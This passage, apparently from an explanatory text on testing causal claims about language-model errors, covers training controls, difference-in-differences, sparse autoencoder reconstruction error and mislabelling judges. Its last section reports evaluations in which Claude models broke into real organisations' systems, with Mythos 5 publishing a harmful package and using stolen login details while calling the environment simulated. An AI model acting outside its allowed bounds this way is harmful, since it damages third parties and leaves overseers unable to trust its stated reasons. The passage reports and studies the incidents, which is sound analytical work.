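| Negated sentences | 68% | 94% |

Training on negated sentences worked, since accuracy reached 68%, close to the 70% the model would reach if it never misread a negation. It also raised accuracy on ordinary questions by 4 points, but training on unrelated material raised it by 3. The negated sentences themselves therefore account for only 1 point, or 7 of the 700 questions.

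A difference that small could easily come from the random seeds. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained a small model three times on the same altered text, and its accuracy on one grammar rule ended at 13%, 28% and 47%. Testing on more questions doesn't reduce this variation, so measuring a small difference reliably requires more training runs.

### Training that helps without correcting anything

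Training can raise a model's score substantially even when it gives the model no information about which answers are right. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which rewards for correct answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a mathematics test by 29.1 points, while random rewards raised it by 21.4 points. Anyone who compared the trained model only with the untrained one would have attributed all 29.1 points to correct feedback.

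Researchers still disagree about why this happens. Qwen may have memorised some of the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that, given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Random rewards helped the Qwen model but did little for Llama or made it worse. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests instead that random rewards can make it easier for a model to use an ability it already has. When the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens, the effect of training depended sharply on whether the prompt still contained instructions for solving a mathematics problem. Training on unrelated material should therefore use the same instructions as training on the error class.

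Training on unrelated material can also improve a model. According to *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), mixing general text into specialised training can improve performance on the specialised task. Comparing the control copies with the original model shows whether the control material helped or harmed them.

### Difference-in-differences

If every copy starts from the same model, comparing the final scores is enough. Sometimes the starting points differ, as when researchers compare two companies' models before and after an update. *Difference-in-differences* then subtracts the change in the control model from the change in the trained one. Suppose an update with many negated sentences takes the invented model from 90% to 94% on ordinary questions, and an update without them takes a rival model from 84% to 87%. The estimated effect of the negated sentences is

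$$(94 - 90) - (87 - 84) = 1 \text{ point}$$

This is correct only if the invented model would also have gained 3 points from an update without the negated sentences. Statisticians call this assumption *parallel trends*. Nobody can check it directly, because that update never happened.

The estimate also depends on whether improvement is measured in percentage points or as a proportion of the error rate. The rival's error rate fell from 16% to 13%, or by about a fifth. If the invented model's error rate had fallen by the same proportion without the negated sentences, the model would have scored 91.9%, and the estimated effect of those sentences would be 2.1 points. The two methods differ most when one model starts much closer to 100% than the other.

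Researchers can at least check whether the trends were parallel beforehand. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of how generative AI affects mathematics students, tested whether trends differed before ChatGPT and repeated the analysis with false starting dates from 2018 to 2021. The retention results passed both checks. Study time among college students was already changing before ChatGPT, so the researchers treated the study-time result only as supporting evidence. For language models, researchers could run the same kind of check on checkpoints saved before the update.

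### Arithmetic practice and word problems

Gangwar, Bhat and Kani (2025) ran a test close to the one described here in *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models*. Small models often set up a word problem correctly and then make a calculation error, such as 6 + 38 = 42. The researchers trained several small models on about 1.3 million arithmetic exercises and then on worked solutions to GSM8K word problems, and trained other copies only on the solutions.

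To measure calculation errors separately, the researchers gave each model a correct solution up to a calculation and had it fill in the result. Arithmetic practice improved accuracy on these calculations by 11.7% on average. Combined with training on a large set of worked solutions, this practice also raised FlanT5-Large's accuracy on new GSM8K problems from 22.4% to 27.7%. Memorised sums don't explain such gains, because two smaller models did almost as well when the researchers removed exercises that shared calculations with the test, apart from single-digit ones.

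However, the models with arithmetic practice had also trained for longer, and no comparison models spent that extra time on unrelated exercises. In another experiment, Gangwar and colleagues mixed the arithmetic into a large collection of general instructions and controlled for the amount of text. The table shows GPT2-Large's accuracy on three sets of word problems.

| Training data | GSM8K | ASDiv | SVAMP |
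|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 15.0% | 24.5% | 19.9% |
| General instructions and arithmetic | 16.3% | 36.9% | 28.1% |
| 90% of the instructions and arithmetic | 12.6% | 36.3% | 29.7% |

The last mixture contains about as much text as the first, and the gains on ASDiv and SVAMP remain, so extra training doesn't explain them. On GSM8K, the model did worse than it did without the arithmetic. But the arithmetic had replaced a tenth of the instructions, some of which taught mathematical reasoning, and losing those may have hurt more than better arithmetic helped. The comparison shows whether arithmetic helps more than the material it replaces. Isolating the effect of fewer calculation errors would require adding an equal amount of unrelated exercises to the full set of instructions.

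A fall in accuracy can be ambiguous too. With a small set of worked solutions, arithmetic practice reduced the GPT-2 models' calculation errors, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 7.9% to 7.4% for the medium model and from 8.5% to 7.1% for the large one. Gangwar and colleagues think the practice had specialised the models in arithmetic and made them harder to adapt. If so, calculation errors may still have been causing wrong answers, and this side effect may have hidden the benefit of reducing them.

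### General practice and surface fixes

Economists would call the training an *instrument*, which a researcher uses to change a suspected cause and see how the outcome responds. An instrument is valid only if it affects the outcome solely through that cause, and training on a class of errors seldom meets this condition. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), choosing training text to suit one test of language understanding improved scores on another such test but lowered them on tests of knowledge.

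The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a case closer to error correction. The developers analysed their model's errors in mathematics and code and looked for training examples that would address them. These examples raised average performance by 1.5 points more than an equal number chosen without regard to the errors. Instruction following was among the abilities that improved most, although the examples were chosen to target only mathematics and code. Fewer mathematical errors are unlikely to explain that improvement, so the selected examples were probably better in some other way.

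Training can also remove an error without removing its cause. In "Which of these animals does not lay eggs?", the right answer is the one animal that differs from the rest. The invented model could learn from such questions to pick the odd one out and ignore the "not". The same shortcut works for "Which of these animals lays eggs?", so accuracy on ordinary questions could rise as well. Both improvements would support the claim about negation, even though the model handled negation no better than before. Statements to mark true or false, such as "Hens do not lay eggs", would expose the shortcut because they offer no options to compare.

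### Right answers from a wrong intermediate preference

A model's answers may also fail to show that a fix is only superficial. *Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) studied pairs of prompts that differ only in a word or phrase, such as a negation, that reverses the right answer. Models often favoured the wrong answer in their middle layers and corrected it in later ones. To check that this wasn't just an artefact of how the layers were read, Deng moved middle-layer activations into a neutral prompt, where they pushed the model toward the wrong answer.

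Deng then trained copies of three models on the same data for the same amount of time. Some copies were trained only to give the right output, while others were also penalised for a preference for the wrong answer in their middle layers. The table shows the strength of that preference, measured by moving activations.

| Model | Before training | Trained on outputs only | Trained with the penalty |
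|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.129 | 0.360 | 0.043 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.230 | 0.378 | 0.068 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.049 | 0.021 | −0.061 |

Training on outputs alone gave all three models perfect accuracy on new prompts, but it made the smaller Qwen model's internal preference for the wrong answer 2.8 times as strong. The preference became weaker in Llama, so such training doesn't always strengthen it.

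Something similar could spoil the test on the invented model. Its later layers might learn to correct misreadings only in the exercises' format, while the middle layers kept misreading. The errors on negated questions would disappear, but misreading could still cause mistakes elsewhere. A researcher who saw no improvement on other tasks would wrongly conclude that misreading had no wider effect.

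It is less clear how much harm the internal preference does. When Deng compressed the middle layers of the larger Qwen model, the copies trained with the penalty kept an average accuracy of 94.3%, compared with 87.2% for those trained on outputs alone. The advantage was statistically significant for two of the three seeds. But the untrained model kept only 69.6%, so training on outputs had made the model more robust to this damage even though it had strengthened the wrong preference.

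Deng also uses the term "difference-in-differences", but for subtracting the model's preference in one prompt from its preference in the paired prompt.

### Preventing a structure from forming

Researchers have also interfered with training to find out whether a later ability depends on a particular internal structure. An early example concerns BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words. During training, some of BERT's attention heads begin to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object, and soon afterwards the model's grammar improves sharply. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, tested whether the improvement needs those heads by adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

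$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting hidden words, $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on the word $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the strongest attention between $x_i$ and a given word in that set. A positive $\lambda$ discourages such attention.

Penalising the structure during training lowered the average score on a grammar test from 74% to 67% over three seeds. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability. That seems too strong, because guessing would score 50%, so the altered models kept about 70% of their advantage over guessing. The penalty also made them worse at predicting words in general. Penalising attention between unrelated words to the same degree would show how much of the damage came from restricting attention at all.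 When the researchers discouraged the structure for only the first 3,000 steps, the model scored 75% on grammar.

Disabling the heads in a finished model would have tested only whether that model depends on them. Chen and colleagues point out that a finished model may depend on a component it could have learned to do without. A component may also help a model learn and then no longer be needed.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) found a case where extra components mainly sped up learning. Induction heads are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. The researchers trained small two-layer networks to match images to labels given earlier in the sequence, which requires this kind of lookup. When they disabled all but one second-layer head from the start, the network still learned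 the task almost perfectly, though more slowly, whichever head they left active.

They also held parts of the computation at their correct values throughout training, so the network had to learn only the rest. This separated three parts of the process: passing information forward from the previous item, finding the matching image and copying its label. More kinds of images delayed the matching, while more labels delayed the copying. The same method could show which of several errors is delaying a larger ability.

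### Does learning from examples depend on copying?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how induction heads appear suddenly in training, just as models get much better at learning from examples in the prompt. Many researchers took this as a sign that the heads make such learning possible. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this by training a 1-billion-parameter model without rewarding it for copying. They left a word out of the loss wherever copying an earlier sequence would have predicted it, which affected 31.7% of the training text.

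The control left out the same number of words at random. After 5,000 steps, the normal model repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy, the control with 93.5%, and the model without the copying signal with 13.3%. The reduced amount of training signal therefore can't explain the loss of copying.

The altered model could still learn from examples. On 34 tasks whose answers it couldn't simply copy from the input, such as naming a country's capital, it averaged 19.5%, close to the normal model's 20.6%. The normal model got some answers right by copying them from the examples, where they happened to appear. When the researchers excluded those answers from the examples, the altered model scored 22.1% and the normal one 15.1%.

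This is good evidence that these abilities can develop without the sudden appearance of strong induction heads. Some copying remained, however, so the abilities may still depend on it. The main results come from a single seed, although two further runs on different hardware showed similar trends.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, instead encouraged copying by inserting short repeated sequences into the training text. This made the induction heads more active, but with equal computation it didn't consistently improve performance. When the researchers disabled the strongest induction heads, the largest relative drop occurred in models trained only on natural text. The inserted sequences had apparently spread copying over more heads without making the models rely on it more. Negation training might likewise strengthen a skill that the model doesn't use elsewhere,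 just as the models in *When Skills Fail to Compose* could perform two skills separately but not together.

### Changing or removing the training text

If researchers suspect that a model learned an error from certain texts, they can train a new model without those texts. Suppose the invented model learned from badly edited quizzes to overlook "not". A copy trained without those quizzes should read negations better, and researchers could use its other results to see what else the misreading had affected. The control would be a copy trained after deleting an equal amount of other text.

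Li and Sreedhar made a more drastic change by training small models on simple stories in which they had replaced "an" with "a" before vowels at different rates.

| Share of "an" replaced | 0% | 50% | 67% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on "a" or "an" | 96% | 67% | 49% | 29% | 13% | 0% |

The models' accuracy on three unrelated grammar rules stayed within 5 points of its original level at every rate, so the edit hadn't damaged the models generally. But contradicting a rule is a stronger intervention than removing evidence for it. Li and Sreedhar cite earlier studies in which models learned a construction even though researchers had withheld all direct examples of it.

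Restoring a rule was harder than destroying it. When trained on web text, the models first learned that a name like "Sue" calls for "she", then reverted to "he", the more common pronoun. Adding examples that support the rule didn't bring it back, even when they were three times as dense as in the stories, where models keep the rule. So a shortage of correct examples might cause an error even if adding more doesn't fix it.

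Removing suspect data can also rule out an explanation. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), one way of selecting training text produced scores 4.13 points higher than random selection. The selected text might have contained test questions, so the researchers deleted everything that shared 13 consecutive words with the tests and retrained from scratch, and the advantage was still 3.40 points. Exact copies of test questions therefore explain little of the gain, though paraphrases may have remained.

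It is hard to remove the errors named in the explanation without removing anything else. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tries to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. It filters individual tokens because deleting whole documents would also remove much harmless text. *DETER* (2026) notes that filters miss some of the targeted material and that stricter filters also remove more of what the model should keep. *Under the Influence* (2026) removes the text that supports particular facts, but only for names that occur in fewer than 30,000 sentences. Deleting the sentences about Europe, for example, would change much more than a few facts.

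Results from small models may not hold for large ones. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that with a large enough model and enough training, unfiltered web text gave better results than any filtered version. For a model with 15 million parameters, unfiltered text seemed unlikely ever to overtake most of the filtered versions. Text that causes errors in a small model may therefore do no harm in a larger one.

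## What if the measuring tools make errors of their own?

Researchers can rarely observe a misreading directly, so some replace part of the model with an approximation that is easier to interpret. Others use a probe or a second language model, called a *judge*, to identify which questions the model misread. These tools also make mistakes, which can create the appearance of an effect or hide a real one.

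### Editing a reconstruction

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation by a sum of a few learned features. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the full activation $x$ as

$$x = \hat{x} + \epsilon(x), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active the feature is (usually zero), and $b$ is a constant. The *reconstruction* $\hat{x}$ leaves out the *reconstruction error* $\epsilon(x)$. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that reconstruction errors can harm a model about as much as cutting its pretraining compute to 10%.

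Suppose a researcher finds a feature that is active when the invented model processes the word "not", and strengthens it on the 300 negated questions. The model normally gets 50% of them right. Replacing its activations with unedited reconstructions lowers this to 42%, and strengthening the feature in those reconstructions brings it back to 50%. Someone who compared the edited model with the original would conclude that strengthening the feature has no effect, although it raised accuracy by 8 points over the unedited reconstructions. If strengthening an irrelevant feature left accuracy at 42%, the same comparison would make that feature look harmful.

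The researcher can avoid this by comparing the edit with an unedited reconstruction, or by adding only the change to the original activation. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), which concerns image models, gives the formula for multiplying the activity $z_k$ of feature $k$ by $\gamma$:

$$x' = x + (\gamma - 1)\,z_k\,v_k$$

When $\gamma = 1$, the activation stays exactly as it was, whereas a plain reconstruction may change it. In *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026), a system for detecting defects in images kept only 96% of its AUROC on average when it used reconstructions, even with no features edited.

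The formula leaves the reconstruction error, and any information in it, unchanged. If part of the invented model's reading is in the error, strengthening the feature changes only the part outside it. This may be another reason why raising autoencoder features corrected none of the 79 missed hazards in the medical triage experiment by Basu and colleagues.

### A random change of the same size

Any change to an activation may do some damage. To find out whether reconstruction error does more than its size would suggest, a researcher can:

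1. replace the activation $x$ with $\hat{x}$ and measure how much the model's predictions change;
2. replace it instead with a random point $x_r$ at the same distance, so that $\lVert x_r - x \rVert = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert$;
3. repeat both on many tokens and compare the average changes.

Wes Gurnee ran this comparison on GPT-2 in 2024 and found that the reconstructions changed the predictions much more than the random points did. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the result on about 2 million tokens but questioned the control. Gurnee's random changes were equally likely in every direction, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. When Lee and Heimersheim moved the activation along the difference between two real activations, the predictions generally changed about as much as they did with the reconstruction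 error. The match was good at layer 6 but varied considerably between layers.

An earlier attempt at a realistic control moved each activation toward another real one. This also subtracts part of the original activation, which Lee and Heimersheim found does extra damage. Reconstruction error could therefore look milder than it is when compared with this control, whereas it looked worse than it is when compared with changes in arbitrary directions.

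Even a perfect match would show only that reconstruction error does as much damage as a typical realistic change of the same size. To support a claim about misread negations, the researcher also has to measure the damage on negated questions, because it might not show up in an average over ordinary web text.

### Small errors and missing features

Researchers often judge an autoencoder by its *explained variance*, the share of the variation in activations that its reconstructions reproduce. This can be a poor guide to which features the autoencoder has found. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. One type explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three features. Another recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features from the same data.

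Even perfect reconstruction doesn't settle which features are real. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that if activations vary along only one direction, infinitely many autoencoders can reconstruct them without error. In the proof, two features point to opposite sides of the real direction, each at an angle $\theta$ to it, and their sideways parts cancel. If a researcher removes one feature, the other moves the activation sideways by

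$$\frac{a}{2}\tan\theta$$

where $a$ is the original length. At 80 degrees, this is 2.8 times the length of the original activation, in a direction along which real activations never vary. Removing such a "feature" could change the answer through a route that is normally dormant, so the result would say little about the feature's usual role.

The part of a representation that an autoencoder misses may also affect the model's output more than its share of the variance suggests. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment that split a model's representation of a concept into a part with 6% to 7% of the variance and a remainder. Replacing the small part with the same part of a second concept's representation put the second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was replaced. An autoencoder that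 missed only the small part would explain more than 90% of the variance but miss most of what determined the output.

The autoencoders in *ReSAE* (2026) explained less variance than ordinary autoencoders but preserved a model's predictions better when used to replace several layers at once.

### Keeping the error as a separate node

Marks and colleagues kept the reconstruction error in their analysis. They treated each feature and each error vector as a node in the model's computation, then estimated every node's indirect effect on the output. Their task was subject-verb agreement, in which a model has to continue "The athlete that the managers like" with "does" rather than "do". They kept the nodes with large effects, called this set the circuit $C$, and set the other nodes to their average values. The circuit's *faithfulness* is

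$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the average preference for the right verb, $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node at its average.

About 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and about 500 did so for the larger Gemma-2-2B. But an error node contains a whole vector, so these counts understate the circuits' complexity. Removing the error nodes in the *residual stream*, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, severely reduced performance. Removing those in the attention and MLP blocks did less harm. Removing a few features could also eliminate the performance, even with every error node in place. The models therefore needed both the features and the errors, and a large effect from removing one doesn't imply a small effect from removing the other.

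Anthropic's circuit-tracing method uses error nodes in a similar way. It replaces MLP blocks with *transcoders*, networks of sparse features that imitate what the blocks compute, and adds error terms to make up the difference. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the resulting model behaves exactly like the original, but only on the input for which the researchers calculated those terms. If a researcher corrected the reading of "not" in this model, the error terms would keep their values from the run in which the model misread the word, whereas the same correction in the original model would probably change the differences those terms represent. The researcher therefore has to repeat the correction in the original model.

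In the main example cited in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 39% of the influence along the graph's paths passed through error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the figure was 63%. These percentages describe weighted paths, so the first doesn't mean that 39% of the variance or of the model's behaviour is unexplained. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that how accurately a transcoder imitates a block can diverge from how well the whole replacement model reproduces the original's behaviour.

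### Missing features, dense signals or distortion

Reconstruction error is partly predictable. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) used a linear formula to predict it from the original activation. On new activations from Gemma and Llama models, the formula explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the autoencoder. A similar formula explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's size. Larger autoencoders mostly made large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

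Researchers have suggested several explanations for the error. Adding a run's own error back can't distinguish them, because $\hat{x} + \epsilon(x)$ is the original activation whatever the error contains. Using a wider autoencoder, or adding an error vector from a different run, is more informative. The table gives the likely results for the invented model.

| Explanation of the error | If the autoencoder has more features | If the error from a plain question replaces that of a negated one |
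|---|---|---|
| It contains features the autoencoder hasn't learned | The error keeps shrinking | The answer may change as if the model had read the question differently |
| It contains dense signals, active on most inputs, that a short sum can't represent | The error levels off | General properties change, such as the model's confidence |
| The autoencoder has added a distortion | The error may level off | Performance suffers, because the new error doesn't cancel the distortion |

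Adding features to an autoencoder does seem to reduce its error only up to a point. A formula that Engels and colleagues fitted to one set of autoencoders implies that 18.6% of the variance would remain unexplained however many features they had. This extrapolates beyond the widths anyone tested, but it suggests that unlearned features don't account for all of the error.

Sun and Stolfo (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, provide evidence that dense signals exist. Some autoencoder features are active on a large share of inputs, and many researchers had suspected that these were accidents of training. When Sun and Stolfo removed the directions these features occupied and retrained the autoencoder, far fewer new dense features formed. Some of the original features tracked a word's position or part of speech. However, the autoencoders did capture these signals, so they are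 only indirect evidence about what is in the error.

Engels and colleagues suspected that the linearly predictable part of the error contains more unlearned features than the rest. New autoencoders trained on each part left 54% of the variance unexplained in the predictable part and 59% in the unpredictable part, a modest difference in the expected direction. Adding either part back improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. The unpredictable part therefore matters, but this result doesn't show why. It could contain useful signals or cancel "introduced error", a term from the published abstract of *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*.

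Marks and colleagues found circuits that come closer to the test in the last column. They included an error node in a circuit only if they estimated that replacing its value with the one from a sentence with a plural subject would noticeably change the model's preference between "does" and "do". Those errors therefore seem to contain information about the subject, which a general distortion would not explain. The autoencoder may still have found the right feature but reconstructed it too weakly, a known side effect of the training penalty they used for Pythia.

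A result in *ScopeSAE* (2026) complicates all three explanations. With this type of autoencoder, the model predicted text better from the reconstructions than from its own activations. *ScopeSAE* splits the error into a part along the direction that most affects the prediction and a part perpendicular to it. Restoring the perpendicular part raised the loss by 0.33, more than cancelling the improvement, while restoring the other part lowered it by 0.111. If reconstructions improved the invented model in this way, a researcher who also edited a feature might attribute the improvement to the edit when it came from the reconstruction.

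### When a judge mislabels the mediator

In the mediation example, the invented model misread 10% of the plain questions and 50% of the negated ones. Suppose the researcher relies on a judge that detects 80% of misreadings and wrongly flags 10% of correct readings. If the true share of misread questions is $p$, the judge records

$$0.80\,p + 0.10\,(1 - p) = 0.10 + 0.70\,p$$

It therefore records 17% for the plain questions and 45% for the negated ones, and the difference shrinks from 40 points to 28.

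The mislabelling also weakens the apparent link between misreading and wrong answers. The judge flags 135 negated questions as misread, but the model read 15 of them correctly. The model also misread 30 of the 165 negated questions the judge doesn't flag. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to whether the answer is right, the model gets 66% of the flagged questions and 37% of the others wrong.

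| Quantity | True value | Value from the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in misreading due to negation | 40 points | 28 points |
| Increase in wrong answers when a negated question is misread | 40 points | 28 points |
| Total indirect effect | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Natural direct effect | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The estimated indirect effect depends on both links, so it falls by half. The total effect is still 0.20, because the researcher knows the wording and the final answer without the judge. The estimated direct effect therefore triples. A researcher might conclude that negation mostly affects the answer without causing misreading, when 80% of its effect actually goes through misreading.

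Random labelling errors therefore bias the indirect effect toward zero here, but other errors can produce an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose the model misread 10% of both the negated and the plain questions, so negation caused no extra misreading. Suppose also that negation led the judge to wrongly flag 30% of the negated questions the model had read correctly. The judge would then record misreading in 35% of the negated questions and 17% of the plain ones, and the 18-point difference would come entirely from the judge's errors.

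A judge that sees the final answer can cause a similar problem. Of the 150 negated questions that the invented model reads correctly, it answers 45 wrongly. If the judge can see that an answer is wrong, it may be more likely to report a mistake in the reasoning. Suppose it flags 18 of the 45 wrong answers and 6 of the 105 right ones. Then 75% of the flagged questions have wrong answers, compared with 21% of the rest. Misreading would appear to raise the error rate by 54 percentage points, even though the model misread none of these questions. Hiding the answer from the judge helps, though the chain of thought often reveals it.

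Mislabelling a confounder can also exaggerate an effect. In the earlier example, the rate of wrong answers was 40 points higher for misread questions, and obscure facts accounted for 20 of those points. If a judge labels some obscure facts as familiar and some familiar ones as obscure, adjusting for its labels will usually remove only some of those 20 points.

If people check a sample of the judge's labels, the researcher can estimate the judge's error rates and use them to correct the recorded share. A recorded share of 45% corresponds to a true share of $(0.45 - 0.10)/0.70 = 50\%$. The sample has to cover both wordings, and both right and wrong answers, because the judge's error rates may differ between them. The correction also becomes less stable as the judge gets worse. If the judge detected only 20% of misreadings and still flagged 10% of correct readings, the researcher would divide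 by 0.10, and an error of 1 percentage point in the recorded share would become an error of 10 points in the corrected share.

### A probe that learned the labelling rule

Jia and Mu's experiment with altered reasoning steps shows how labels can skew a probe's results. They trained probes on Gemma's activations around the altered step to predict whether the model would ignore the error, correct it or reach a wrong answer. At first, they labelled the continuations mainly with a keyword rule that counted words such as "wait" or "actually" as signs of a correction. Some of the false statements they had inserted contained such words, so the label partly depended on the kind of error inserted.

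With these labels, a probe reached 99.9% accuracy. When a language model relabelled the continuations, the same kind of probe on the same activations reached 75.0%. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 67%. The first probe had largely learned to recognise the kind of inserted error, which is easy to read from the activations but does little to predict what the model will do next.

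Jia and Mu's conclusion that label quality limits a probe's accuracy holds for random mistakes. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, even a probe that reads the behaviour perfectly will match only about 90% of them. But mistakes that follow a pattern in the input can raise the measured accuracy, because the probe can learn the pattern. Testing the probe separately on each kind of inserted error would have exposed this problem, because the probe could no longer gain accuracy by recognising the kind of error.

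Even with better labels, the probe's direction did not cause the behaviour. Jia and Mu added the direction associated with wrong answers to Gemma's activations at various strengths. None of the 726 continuations that had ignored the error became wrong, and random directions had about the same effect as the probe's. Using eight directions at the strongest setting changed 14 of 57 wrong continuations.

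### Checking the judge against people

The judge's labels depended heavily on its instructions. Jia and Mu gave it four versions of them and had it re-examine the 15,336 continuations that hadn't counted as wrong. The share it labelled as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The number of wrong answers stayed the same only because the judge never re-examined those cases.

Two people then labelled 500 continuations independently, without seeing the existing labels. They agreed 97.4% of the time, and always on whether the final answer was wrong. Jia and Mu settled 12 of the 13 disagreements in favour of the annotator who agreed with the original label, and excluded the 13th. The resulting labels matched the originals 96.2% of the time on whether the answer was wrong, but only 76.0% of the time on all three categories. Most of the mismatches involved continuations originally labelled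 as corrections. The annotators found that 86 of these 119 had ignored the error.

The mistakes in labelling answers as wrong were fewer but may have done more harm, because they all came from BBH, the hardest of the three benchmarks. In a sample of 35 BBH continuations labelled as wrong, 14 had the right answer. The program that extracted the answers had often picked up a stray "A" from the text.

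These mistakes widened the difference between BBH and the other benchmarks, whereas random mistakes would have tended to shrink it. Among 60 continuations chosen at random, the original labels gave error propagation rates of 44% on BBH and 19% on MMLU, while the human labels gave 24% and 15%, reducing the gap from about 25 points to 9. These figures are imprecise because the sample included only 25 BBH and 27 MMLU continuations, but the comparison between the two benchmarks is clearly weaker evidence for the effect of difficulty than it first appeared. The comparison between subjects within MMLU is less affected, since the annotators found no such mistakes there.

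Jia and Mu also took a probe that predicted whether Gemma would ignore the error and compared its predictions with human labels from an earlier pilot study. The probe had matched the judge's labels 78.1% of the time, but it matched the human labels on 66.7% of 198 continuations (95% interval 59.8% to 72.9%). Always predicting "ignored" would have matched 60.6%, which falls within that interval, so the probe may have been no better than that constant guess.

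## Did the model misbehave because it was mistaken?

People can check whether a model misread a question by comparing its restatement with the original. They have less evidence to check a developer's claim that an agent did something harmful because of a false belief. The agent in the earlier example deleted a folder it was told not to delete. If a misreading was the cause, the agent would have left the folder alone if it had read the instruction correctly, and training it to read better would prevent such accidents. But if it would have deleted the folder anyway, because that was the quickest way to finish its task, that training wouldn't prevent the deletion.

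### An explanation that Anthropic withdrew

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The tests required a model to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic had told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the break-ins to the models' false belief that the real systems were part of the exercise. It therefore classed the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which the fault lies in the model's own behaviour.

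The evidence that the models believed this came mainly from their chains of thought, which often described the internet as simulated. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions, and recklessness, in which it pursues its task even when this could cause harm.

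In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, it had written that doing this on the real internet would not be acceptable, but it later decided that the internet it had reached was simulated, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026.

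### Two explanations for one action

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses a practical definition of belief, in which a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. If we know what an agent wants and what it does, we can often work out what it believes. Hunger or fear is usually a reasonable guess at an animal's motive, but a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, so several combinations of them can fit the same action.

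Mythos 5 may have attacked its target only because it believed the target was simulated. Or it may have thought the target could be real but given more weight to finishing the task. Its chain of thought doesn't show which explanation is right, because a model inclined to continue could describe its surroundings in whatever way justifies continuing.

Anthropic later rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and ran Mythos 5 on it 150 times. The model took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. In all of these, it described something as fake, either the whole environment (76%) or only the people and companies it dealt with (24%). This pattern fits the false-belief explanation, but it would also appear if the model always found a justification for its next step. The model was also right this time, since the environment was simulated.

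To separate the two explanations, researchers have to change what the model believes and see whether it acts differently. This is difficult because a model may interpret the same kind of edit in different ways. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise. When they cast Gemini as a secret agent, it almost always dropped the role once they told it to stop roleplaying. They think the Qwen prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, while Gemini treated the secret agent prompt as fiction. Similarly, a model told that a server is real could believe it, treat theAI-written statement as part of the game, or take it as an instruction to leave the server alone.

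### Making the target look more real

Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 transcript at action 58, when the model was exploring which services it could reach, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the package. The researchers added either signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details, or signs of a simulation, then let the model continue for five turns. Another Claude model supplied the tool outputs, so the replays could not match the original environment exactly. The table shows the results at action 67.

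| Evidence added | Model says the target may be real | Model acts outside the test's bounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 11% | about 45% |
| Signs of a real system | 88% | about 45% |
| Signs of a simulation | almost never | about 45% |

At action 58, the model acted out of bounds in roughly 74% to 89% of replays, with no clear difference between the conditions.

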